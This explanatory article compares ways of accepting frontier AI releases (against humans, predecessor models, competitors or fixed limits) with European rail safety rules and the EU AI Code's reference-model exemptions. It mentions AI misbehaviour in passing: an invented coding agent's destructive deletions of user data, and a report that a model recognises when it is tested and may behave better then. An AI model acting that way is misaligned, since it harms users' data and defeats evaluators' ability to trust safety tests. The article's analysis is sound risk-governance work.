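# Should frontier AI releases be judged against humans, earlier models or a fixed limit?

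## What is decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (both 2026), is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It can draft a contract and then work for hours on a programming job, so its developer cannot list all its uses beforehand. Before such a model goes to customers, somebody has to judge whether the harm it may cause is acceptable. One way is to set a limit and check that the model stays within it. Another is to compare the model with something people already accept, such as the engineers who now do the work or the model it will replace. European railways have long accepted new systems by comparison, under a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). AI developers adopted the method later, and they do not agree on what to compare their models with.

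### Who decides

In most cases the developer decides whether to release a model. The United States has no federal licence for AI models, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, does not create one. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A week before the order was signed, the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that even a leaked draft with a 90-day window was about as modest an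 intervention as the government could put on paper. They also noted that frontier developers had already signed agreements with the Commerce Department for testing before release.

Less than two weeks after the signing, the government nonetheless told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and the company shut both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. An unnamed source told Axios the reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, so similarity to a competitor's model counted as grounds for caution. Outsiders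 know little about the standard the government applies. It declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In the European Union the developer also decides, but under more explicit duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers who sign it commit to writing down criteria for acceptable risk, checking the model against them, and using the result to decide whether to go ahead. If the risk is too high, they add protections and assess the model again. They repeat this until every identified risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research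 centre at Georgetown University.

A developer usually decides how to release a model as well as whether to release it. It can open the model to everyone or only to chosen partners. It can keep the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, or publish the parameters for anyone to download, which it can't undo. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision.

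### Safety frameworks, safeguards and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before release. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that helped to introduce the idea. All twelve frameworks include protections for deployment, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt a release. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

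Most frameworks follow two steps, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, described in a 2025 report. The developer first tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold, meaning an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for models that can help a novice create known biological or chemical threats, and the company commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Deciding how much is sufficient is hard, and the frameworks are often vague about it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and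 nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the gaps concern what companies have committed to do, though low scores are perhaps unsurprising for new documents judged by the standards of older industries.

Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and limiting who has access. Two models with equal abilities can carry very different risks if their safeguards differ. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards "inherent" and the risk after them "residual". The release decision concerns the residual risk. The developer describes its tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Outsiders who want to compare two models will usually have to start with their system cards, although Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted this kind of documentation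 unevenly.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capabilities are what it can do, including when a determined user pushes it, and its propensities are what it tends to do. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's systems may well be able to delete the customer database, but how often it does so when nobody wanted that depends on its propensities. CSET's example of a propensity is a model's tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

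Safety frameworks deal mainly with capabilities. The EU Code also emphasizes them. Under Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. This makes sense for deliberate misuse. If a model can guide a novice to a pathogen, it matters little that it never volunteers the instructions, because a dangerous user will ask for them. For accidents, a list of capabilities is of little use, and evaluators need to know how often the model causes them. A human engineer with the right password can also delete a company's database, but companies give engineers the password because they so rarely do this.

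Neither a capability nor a propensity is yet a risk. Safety standards define risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and for a system that performs the same kind of task many times, probability becomes frequency. If harm of type *i* occurs with frequency *f*ᵢ per task and has severity *s*ᵢ, the expected harm per task is the sum of the products:

*r* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …

Because risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can carry equal risk. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and that they often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is trying to attack whom, that affect its likelihood and severity.

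### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the candidate baselines

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a system, without comparison to another. In the simplest case, it is the expected harm per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Marginal risk is the risk in a situation with the new model minus the risk in a baseline situation, so it can't be interpreted unless the baseline is stated. It is negative when the new model makes things safer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and so provide little evidence for estimating absolute risk.

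The acceptance threshold is the highest level of risk at which a system may be released. It differs from a capability threshold, which only triggers further safeguards. Under a rule of comparison, the acceptance threshold is the baseline's risk, so a new model may be released if its marginal risk (its risk minus the baseline's) is zero or less.

Four baselines recur in the debate:

- People who do the same work: the standard is the harm that they cause in the tasks the model would take over.
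- The predecessor: the standard is the same developer's earlier model, which the new one succeeds.
- A competitor's model: the standard is the risk from a model that another company has already released.
- A fixed date: the standard is the world with the technology of a chosen year, such as 2023, whatever has come out since.

The predecessor and the competitor's model are rolling baselines, which newer releases keep replacing. A date stays where it is.

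Developers do not always make clear what they are comparing a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies, finds the policies inconsistent about whether the comparison is with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A threshold that appears to measure capability alone can also include a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, counts only the help a model gives beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. Some companies use more than one baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2025 measured risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but allowed the company to reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

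The alternative to comparing a model with humans or earlier models is a fixed limit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator, not the manufacturer, sets that figure, and a new aircraft can improve on an old one and still not meet it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. In testing, the agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting data its user needed, in 4 of every 10,000 tasks. The figures here are invented. Assume that the tasks are alike, every destructive action does the same damage, and the rates are exact.

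| Compared with | Destructive actions per 10,000 tasks | New agent's difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 5 | 1 fewer | Pass |
| Human engineers | 3 | 1 more | Fail |
| Competitor's model | 8 | 4 fewer | Pass |
| Fixed limit | 2 | 2 more | Fail |

The agent is the same in every row, so the choice of baseline determines whether it is released. A developer free to choose the baseline after seeing the results could release any agent with a rate of 8 or less and truthfully report that it was no worse than an accepted system. The table has no row for a baseline set at a fixed date, but for this kind of work a date before coding agents came into use would give a result close to that for human engineers.

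The comparisons also assume that the incidents are equally severe. If the predecessor's five incidents were lost scratch files and the new agent's four were lost customer records, the pass in the first row would mean very little. The differences in the table also equal marginal risk only where the new agent takes over work from the system in that row. Every 10,000 tasks that move to it from the competitor's model result in four fewer destructive actions, while every 10,000 that move from human engineers result in one more. Where the agent does work that nobody would otherwise have done, all four destructive actions per 10,000 tasks are additional.

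This last case shows how a model can pass a comparison while total harm goes up. Suppose the predecessor handled a million tasks a month and took 500 destructive actions. The new agent is cheaper and better, so customers give it two million tasks a month, and it takes 800 destructive actions. The total has risen by 60% even though the rate per task has fallen by a fifth. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the extra million tasks were worth, and on whether there was ever good reason to accept 500 a month. A developer or regulator that wants to judge releases by comparison therefore has to decide which baseline to use and whether being no worse than that baseline is enough.

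## How European rail safety accepts a new system by comparison

A railway replacing its signalling must also choose between a comparison and a fixed limit, but it has written rules to follow. French law requires new metros and trams to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. On main lines, an EU regulation allows a railway to justify a change by comparing it with a similar system already in service. The French rule concerns total risk, while the EU comparison works hazard by hazard. A new system can therefore pass one and fail the other, although engineers sometimes treat them as one principle.

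### GAMAB and its French legal form

The usual reference for GAMAB is EN 50126, the European standard on the reliability and safety of railway equipment. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (2016), by Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, three engineers at the Swiss Federal Railways, cites the standard for this principle. French law uses "equivalent" instead of "good", so the acronym becomes GAME. The legal duty dates from a decree of May 9, 2003, according to *Démonstration GAME*, a guide by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

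The current wording is in Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017). Whoever designs, builds or modifies a guided transport system must ensure that its overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties is at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems or subsystems. The first comparison takes account of how good engineering practice has developed, and the second takes account of experience with the comparable systems. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022), on local passenger railways, compares the overall safety of a line with the existing level or with lines offering comparable services, but doesn't mention good practice or experience. France also applies GAME to automated road transport, as STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains.

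"Globally" means that the total counts. With frequencies *f* and severities *s* as in the previous section, the condition is

(*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …) for the new system ≤ (*f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …) for the existing one.

Any single term may be larger for the new system if other terms are smaller by at least as much. The new system must be at least as safe overall, but it need not be safer. Matching the old system is not always enough, however, because the 2017 decree requires the existing level of safety to take account of newer practice.

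Suppose a city replaces an old metro line with a driverless one that carries the same passengers. These invented figures are expected deaths per century:

| Type of accident | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and derailments | 2 | 3 |
| Falls from the platform | 10 | 4 |
| Passengers caught in doors | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The new line is worse on collisions and doors, but its total is lower by four, so it passes on a plain reading of GAMAB.

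It would probably fail in France. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide to the 2017 decree, distinguishes "collective" accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, from "individual" ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. A builder may not offset a higher collective risk with lower individual risks, because collective accidents are so grave and attract so much attention, so the city would have to bring collisions back down to 2. The guide does not rule out offsetting the extra door deaths with the gain at the platform edge, since both are individual risks.

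STRMTG also doesn't let builders offset a new tram line's risks with the lives it may save by drawing people out of their cars. If it did, any tram safer than a car would pass, and the safety of new tram systems would gradually fall towards that of roads. The guide isn't binding, but builders who follow it can expect the authorities to presume they comply with the decree.

GAME is also less numerical than the inequality above suggests. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative proof unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact. Builders instead show that they have analysed the system as a whole, and that each measure meets a recognised standard or matches a measure already in service. They may use numbers for a single function, such as door control.

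### Two other rules: ALARP and MEM

British railways mostly use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it would remove. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, under which an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The industry converts risk into money using a "value of preventing a fatality", which was about £1.6 million when *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) was written. According to the same guidance, companies became risk-averse because they were long unsure how to weigh cost against risk.

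ALARP needs no reference system, and it can require more than GAMAB. Suppose a detector on the new metro line would prevent one of the three expected collision deaths per century. Preventing 0.01 deaths a year is worth £16,000 a year at the British figure. The operator therefore has to install the detector if it costs £10,000 a year, even though the line is already safer overall than the old one, but may leave it out if it costs £1 million a year.

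MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", comes from Germany and limits the risk to each person. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of older children, and allows a technical system to add only a small fraction of that rate. Bianco and colleagues give the limit for a rail passenger as one-twentieth of MEM, or 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, which puts MEM at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The Swiss railways use a higher limit of 10⁻⁴ for train drivers, reasoning that a driver can do more than a passenger to prevent an accident. That figure is derived from ordinary accidents at work.

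The result therefore depends on how many people share the risk. The new metro line causes 0.11 deaths a year. If all the victims are regular passengers and the line has 50,000 regular passengers, each bears a risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, well below the limit. If it has only 5,000, each bears a risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit, although the risk on the old line was even higher.

| Rule | What it compares | When the new system passes |
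|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Total risk of the new and existing systems | The new total is no higher |
| ALARP | Cost of each further precaution and the risk it removes | No reasonably practicable precaution is left |
| MEM | Risk to one person and a fixed limit | No passenger's risk exceeds 10⁻⁵ deaths a year |

These rules can also work together. The signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways first checks each hazard against the individual limits and, where a risk exceeds them, takes measures regardless of cost. Below the limits it applies ALARP, but multiplies the cost of an accident by 0.8 times the square root of its severity, because the public reacts more strongly to one large accident than to many small ones with the same number of deaths. A death in an accident that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as a death in an accident that kills one.

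Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting is controversial, and it can reverse a GAMAB result. Suppose every collision on the metro kills 100 people and every other accident kills one. The old line then scores 26.4 weighted deaths per century and the new line 30.4, so the new line is now worse. Anyone applying a rule that compares totals must therefore first decide how to add up different kinds of harm, because the word "globally" does not specify how.

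### Which changes need an assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the EU rules. It replaced a 2009 regulation and has applied since May 21, 2015. One of its aims is commercial, because countries may have used safety requirements to keep out foreign competitors, and a common method makes it easier for one country to accept another's assessment. The regulation covers technical, operational and organisational changes, so a new staffing structure can need an assessment, just as a new train can. The duties fall on the "proposer", usually the train operator or the company that manages the track.

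If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer need not apply the risk management process. If it has some effect, the proposer judges whether the change is "significant", using the six criteria in Article 4:

- Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- Novelty: how new the change is to the railway sector, and how new it is to the organisation making it.
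- Complexity of the change.
- Monitoring: whether the proposer would be unable to watch the system throughout its life and intervene.
- Reversibility: whether the proposer would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
- Additionality: how significant the change is when the proposer also counts recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged not significant.

Additionality stops a railway from splitting a significant change into insignificant parts. If a company raises the speed on a line by 5 km/h in each of four years, and judges each of the first three increases insignificant, it has to consider in the fourth year whether an increase of 20 km/h is significant. The Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, explains this rule in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018), guidance from when Britain was still in the EU. The company has to look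 back to the last full assessment or to May 2013, whichever is later.

The criteria have no thresholds or order of priority, and the proposer applies them by "expert judgement". If the proposer decides that a change is not significant, it only has to document why. The independent assessor who examines significant changes cannot question that decision, according to the Office of Rail and Road, although a national safety authority may check how the proposer reached it. The proposer therefore decides whether the full process applies to its own change, which is arguably the weakest point of the scheme.

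### From hazards to a reference system

For a significant change, the proposer defines the system and lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. The proposer can set aside hazards whose risk is negligible. The Office of Rail and Road gives the examples of a meteorite strike, which is too unlikely to matter, and a paper cut, which is too minor. The combined risk from the hazards set aside must not exceed a defined share of the overall risk.

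For every other hazard the proposer must show that the risk is acceptable, using at least one of three principles:

- Codes of practice: the proposer applies written rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that control the hazard.
- Comparison with a similar system: the proposer uses a reference system.
- Explicit risk estimation: the proposer estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be, and judges the result against a criterion.

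Jan van Veen, a rail safety consultant, gives examples of codes and comparison in *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014). If legislation sets how fast a train must be able to brake, and a new train meets that requirement, nobody has to ask whether its braking is safe enough. A builder can rely on comparison for a station platform, because railways have built platforms in more or less the same way for over 170 years. Estimating the risks of something entirely new is harder, because much of the data will be educated guesses and analysts can only list the risks they can imagine.

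The proposer may choose among the principles and use different ones for different hazards, and the assessor may not impose a choice. French practice under GAME is stricter, since STRMTG lets builders use comparison only where no relevant standard exists.

Not every existing system will do as a reference. The European Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", and point 2.4.2 of Annex I sets four minimum conditions:

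- (a) Use has already proven its safety level acceptable, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country that is to introduce the change.
- (b) Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- (c) Its operating conditions are similar.
- (d) Its environmental conditions are similar.

Under condition (a), past approval is not enough. A signalling system from the 1970s may have run for decades without a serious accident, but a railway can't use it to justify a new one if the authorities would refuse it today. This stops railways from using comparison to keep old standards in place. It also means the comparison depends on a separate standard, because someone has to know what would qualify today.

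The French guide has similar requirements but adds that a reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. STRMTG prefers a reference that entered service recently. Builders should compare metros with metros and trams with trams. They must also identify every point on which good practice has advanced since the reference was built, and either meet the newer practice or justify the difference. Even then, matching an existing system does not guarantee approval. STRMTG doubts that "comparable system" always has a meaning for the way a tramway fits into city streets, because traffic, speeds and road users differ so much between sites.

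The Office of Rail and Road considers it unlikely that service history alone can prove a high-integrity technical system safe enough, because such systems must fail so rarely. Suppose the requirement is no more than one dangerous failure in a billion operating hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a railway needs about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 units running 20 hours a day accumulates 7.3 million hours a year, so reaching that total would take about 410 years. The proposer therefore also needs evidence of how engineers built the reference system, such as its backup components and quality controls, and the new system has to meet the same safety requirements.

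### What follows from a match or a deviation

If a reference system meets the four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable under point 2.4.3. The proposer may take the safety requirements for the new system from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records, and enters them in a register of hazards. The proposer does not have to estimate those risks again, which saves a great deal of work and is perhaps the method's main practical attraction.

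If the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer must show under point 2.4.4 that it is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. Suppose a new platform copies an existing one, but trains will pass it at 200 km/h instead of 120. The railway might find another platform that trains pass at 200 km/h and that has a good safety record, or follow a recognised standard on how far back passengers must stand. If it shows that the new platform is at least as safe as the existing one, the risks count as acceptable, as they would have without the deviation.

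Under point 2.4.5, a proposer that cannot show equal safety must find additional safety measures for the deviations, using a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. On the platform, this might mean a barrier that opens only when a train has stopped. The railway may still build the platform after a failed comparison if the proposer can justify it by one of these other methods.

An independent assessment body examines how the proposer applied the process and what results it reached. The proposer normally appoints this body and may use an in-house team if it is competent and independent. The Office of Rail and Road looks for separate line management, no part in developing the safety measures and no undue commercial influence. The proposer decides how to respond to the assessor's report, but must justify and document any disagreement. It then declares in writing that all identified risks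 are under control. A national authority may demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

Other rail rules require more of the assessor. Under EN 50126, which equipment suppliers tend to follow, the assessor gives a professional view on whether the product is fit for its intended use. *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, a comparison by the safety consultancy Risktec, rates this as more demanding than the regulation's check on process and results. The French government requires an assessor independent of the client, the designer, the builder and the operator, which seems to rule out most in-house teams.

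### Single hazards and totals

Bianco and colleagues describe the EU comparison with a reference system as an application of GAMAB. The regulation's text does not quite support this. A reference system makes acceptable only "the risks associated with the hazards covered by" it, and the proposer considers whether it covers one, several or all of the hazards. If the new system has *n* hazards in common with the reference, the proposer has to show

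*f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ (new) ≤ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ (reference) for every *i* from 1 to *n*,

whereas GAMAB requires only that the sum is no higher. A system that is no worse on any hazard is also no worse in total, provided it brings no new hazards. The reverse does not hold.

Applying both tests to the invented metro line, for the sake of argument, shows how they differ. Under the regulation, the new line passes on platform falls because it is better than the old one. It is worse on collisions and doors, so the comparison fails for both, and the operator needs additional measures or a different argument. The six deaths per century that the new line prevents at the platform edge don't offset either failure. If the driverless line can also fail because of a software fault that the old line could not have had, under GAMAB the operator can accept that risk as long as the total risk is still lower. Under the regulation,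 the comparison with the old line doesn't cover the new hazard, so the operator has to deal with it by other means.

European rail safety rules also consider combined risk in two cases. In an explicit risk estimate, the proposer may judge all the hazards together if the acceptance criterion allows it. The EU also has common safety targets for entire national railways, which the European Commission introduced so that current safety performance would not fall in any member state. Checking against these targets can reveal a decline that nobody noticed while approving changes one at a time, but the targets aren't used to decide whether a particular new system may enter service.

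### The design targets

The regulation also contains fixed numbers, which the Commission revised in 2015. They apply to failures of technical functions where the proposer has not already shown the risk to be acceptable through a code or a reference system. The number depends on how severe an accident the failure could credibly lead to without any further failure. For a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the figure is 10⁻⁷.

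For the fleet of 1,000 units, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means about one failure in 137 years, and 10⁻⁷ means one in about 16 months. A low rate of random failures does not reveal systematic faults, such as a design error that recurs whenever certain conditions occur together, so the proposer must also control these through suitable safety and quality processes.

The targets are absolute in that a proposer can meet them without knowing how often any existing system fails. They apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems but not to purely mechanical equipment, and a country may not use them as targets for its whole railway. They are also the strictest targets that a country can normally require before it recognises another country's assessment.

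Even these numerical targets can be adjusted by comparison with existing safety. Point 2.5.10 allows a country to ask for a stricter target, through a formally notified national rule, where it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. Point 2.5.11 allows a proposer to use a less strict target for a specific hazard if it can demonstrate that the existing level will be maintained. The Office of Rail and Road knew of no country that had notified a stricter rule by September 2018.

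### The regulation in use

The Commission has amended the 2013 regulation once, in 2015, and there is no sign of a replacement by late 2026, though a revision is under discussion. In February 2025 the EU's rail agency asked for a mandate to review the regulation and four related ones. *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025), the agency's case for the review, does not propose to change the risk assessment process in Annex I, which contains the rules on reference systems. It aims to make the text clearer and raises the possibility of extending the process to cover everyday operations as well as changes.

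They report that in practice, after 20 years of EU legislation meant to move railways from following rules to assessing risks, the sector "still struggles" to apply the underlying standards. The agency recommends more training, with concrete examples in engineers' own languages. This criticism concerns risk assessment in general, so it does not show that comparison works worse than codes or explicit estimates. Comparison may well be easier for a company with little experience of risk analysis.

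There appear to be no published figures on how often proposers use a reference system, or on how systems accepted this way later perform. The regulation required the agency to report by May 2018 on experience with it, including significance decisions, cases in which codes of practice controlled all the hazards, and overall effectiveness. It did not require a separate analysis of reference systems. European railways have few serious accidents, and van Veen considers those in western Europe safe enough. But he points out that the method starts from the premise that the current situation is safe. A good overall record supports that premise for railways, but it doesn't show how much of the record is due to comparison and how much to detailed technical standards and a long habit of caution.

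## The case for comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer that replaces one of its own models is well placed to compare the two because it still has both on its servers and can run the same tests on each, with and without safeguards. Outsiders can't do this from published results. Google DeepMind warns in its system card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) that it has improved its safety tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A fair comparison requires running the current tests on the older model.

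The developer also knows how the predecessor behaves in use. It has complaints, incident reports and logs from real work, whereas for the new model it has only tests. Comparison also gets round a difficulty with absolute risk, which is that nobody knows how failures in a test translate into harm in the world. Suppose that a model's rate of harm in use, *r*, equals its failure rate in a test, *q*, multiplied by an unknown factor *k*. If *k* is the same for both models, it cancels:

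*r* (new) / *r* (old) = *kq* (new) / *kq* (old) = *q* (new) / *q* (old)

In the invented example of the coding agents, the predecessor took 5 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks. If the predecessor fails 20% of a set of deliberately difficult test tasks and the new agent fails 16%, the ratio is 0.8, and the developer can expect about 4 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks from the new agent. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer has no such record and can't estimate either model's rate. The ratio would still be evidence that the new model carries a fifth less risk.

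This argument assumes that *k* stays the same, and it may not. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave better then than in real use, which makes its *k* larger. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can tell when it is being tested, and that it is stronger on "situational awareness" than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Holding back a safer successor can also do harm, because customers keep using the old agent, which takes one more destructive action in every 10,000 tasks. The fixed limit of 2 in the example would block the new agent but leave the old one in use, even though the old one exceeds the limit by more. With these figures, releasing the new agent reduces total harm if it increases the number of tasks by less than 25%. This is probably the best argument for using the predecessor as a baseline, but it assumes that the old model stays on sale if the new one is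 not released. A developer that finds both unsafe could withdraw the old one too.

### Which models can serve as a reference

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers make limited use of comparisons with earlier models. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer is excused from some testing and reporting duties if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

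The reference need not be the immediate predecessor. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- Acceptance: either the model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the full assessment. In the second case its developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, must have received a report on it.
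- Visibility: the developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- No contrary evidence: there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

In the full assessment, the developer judges each risk mostly by tiers it has defined itself. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the reports to the AI Office as "basically system cards". The developer has to send the AI Office the report, but nothing in Appendix 2 requires the Office to approve the model.

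Developers may assume that they have enough visibility into their own models. To use another company's model as the reference, they need all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters, so they will nearly always use one of their own.

According to the glossary, such comparisons also concern a single version of each model. Anthropic, for example, releases one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with a different level of safeguards. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to compare each form separately, and one might pass while the other failed.

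### The tests for the new model

Appendix 2.2 contains three tests, which the developer again applies risk by risk:

- Scenarios: after identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- Benchmarks: the new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, whether of general capabilities or of capabilities specific to the risk. The benchmarks may be "light-weight" but must be at least state of the art.
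- Known differences: the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and it has no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

As an exception to the benchmark test, developers may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. The European Commission puts no number on "minor" or "material".

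The "safety margin" in the same appendix, by contrast, makes the tests stricter, because the developer must allow for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference. Suppose the new model scores 40% on a hacking benchmark and the reference 41%, with an error of three points either way. The new model could easily be better at hacking, so a developer applying the margin properly would not rely on a one-point difference. The margin must be "sufficiently wide", and the developer decides how wide that is.

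Most flagship successors would fail the benchmark test, because developers build them to score higher. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows users' intentions. It also quotes an outside tester who found a "meaningful step change" in performance over earlier models. A developer can't use Appendix 2 for such a model, however well it behaves, and has to assess it in full. The clause suits smaller or cheaper models and minor updates. It doesn't support the argument for releasing a more capable successor because it behaves better than the model it replaces.

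A model that has used the exemptions apparently cannot serve as a reference for later models. The European Commission does not state this outright, but it follows from two provisions. A model released after July 10, 2025 must have completed the full assessment to serve as a reference. Under the rule on references that lose their status, the developer may later have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that same assessment, so a model still missing those parts has not completed it. If model A went through the full assessment and model B relied on A, the developer has to compare model C with A and not with B, so small permitted increases can't build up from one model to the next. The developer can still make B a reference by completing the parts it skipped.

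A reference model loses its status if, for example, users discover that it can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to meet all the requirements those models were allowed to skip. A model similar to the failed reference may well have the same flaw, and six months is a long time in this industry. Even during that period, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

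### What the developer no longer has to do

The status removes or reduces five duties. Some exemptions apply to a single risk, while others depend on the whole model or on everything the developer sells.

| Duty | What it normally involves | The exemption requires the status for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | The risk in question |
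| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | The risk in question |
| Regular updates | The developer updates its report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among its most capable | Every identified risk |
| Summary of the report | The developer publishes a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The model |
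| Summary of the safety framework | The developer publishes a summary on the same condition | All of the developer's models |

The developer must still identify the risks, test the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office. In the report, it must justify its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similarly safe or safer. It must also keep monitoring the model in use and reporting serious incidents.

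METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, interprets the exemptions somewhat more broadly. It allows "lighter-touch evaluations" by the developer itself and less monitoring after release, whereas the chapter's section on monitoring lifts only the duty to give evaluators access. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

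Suppose a developer wants to launch a large model and a smaller, cheaper one on the same day, and has put the large one through the full assessment. These invented scores are the results of its tests:

| Benchmark | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 82% | 70% |
| Biology | 55% | 41% |
| Hacking | 36% | 44% |

The small model is better at hacking because the developer trained it heavily on code. It passes the benchmark test for biological risk, so the developer doesn't have to hire outside evaluators for that risk if the model also has equally strong safeguards and opens no new route to harm. But it fails the test for cyber risk, so outside evaluators have to test it for that.

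Lower scores would not be enough if the developer published the small model's parameters, because users could then strip out its safeguards. If the large model is acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests, the small one would fail the test of known differences. The developer also has to consider whether a lower price creates a materially different scenario for manipulation. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, a fraudster can afford ten times as many conversations.

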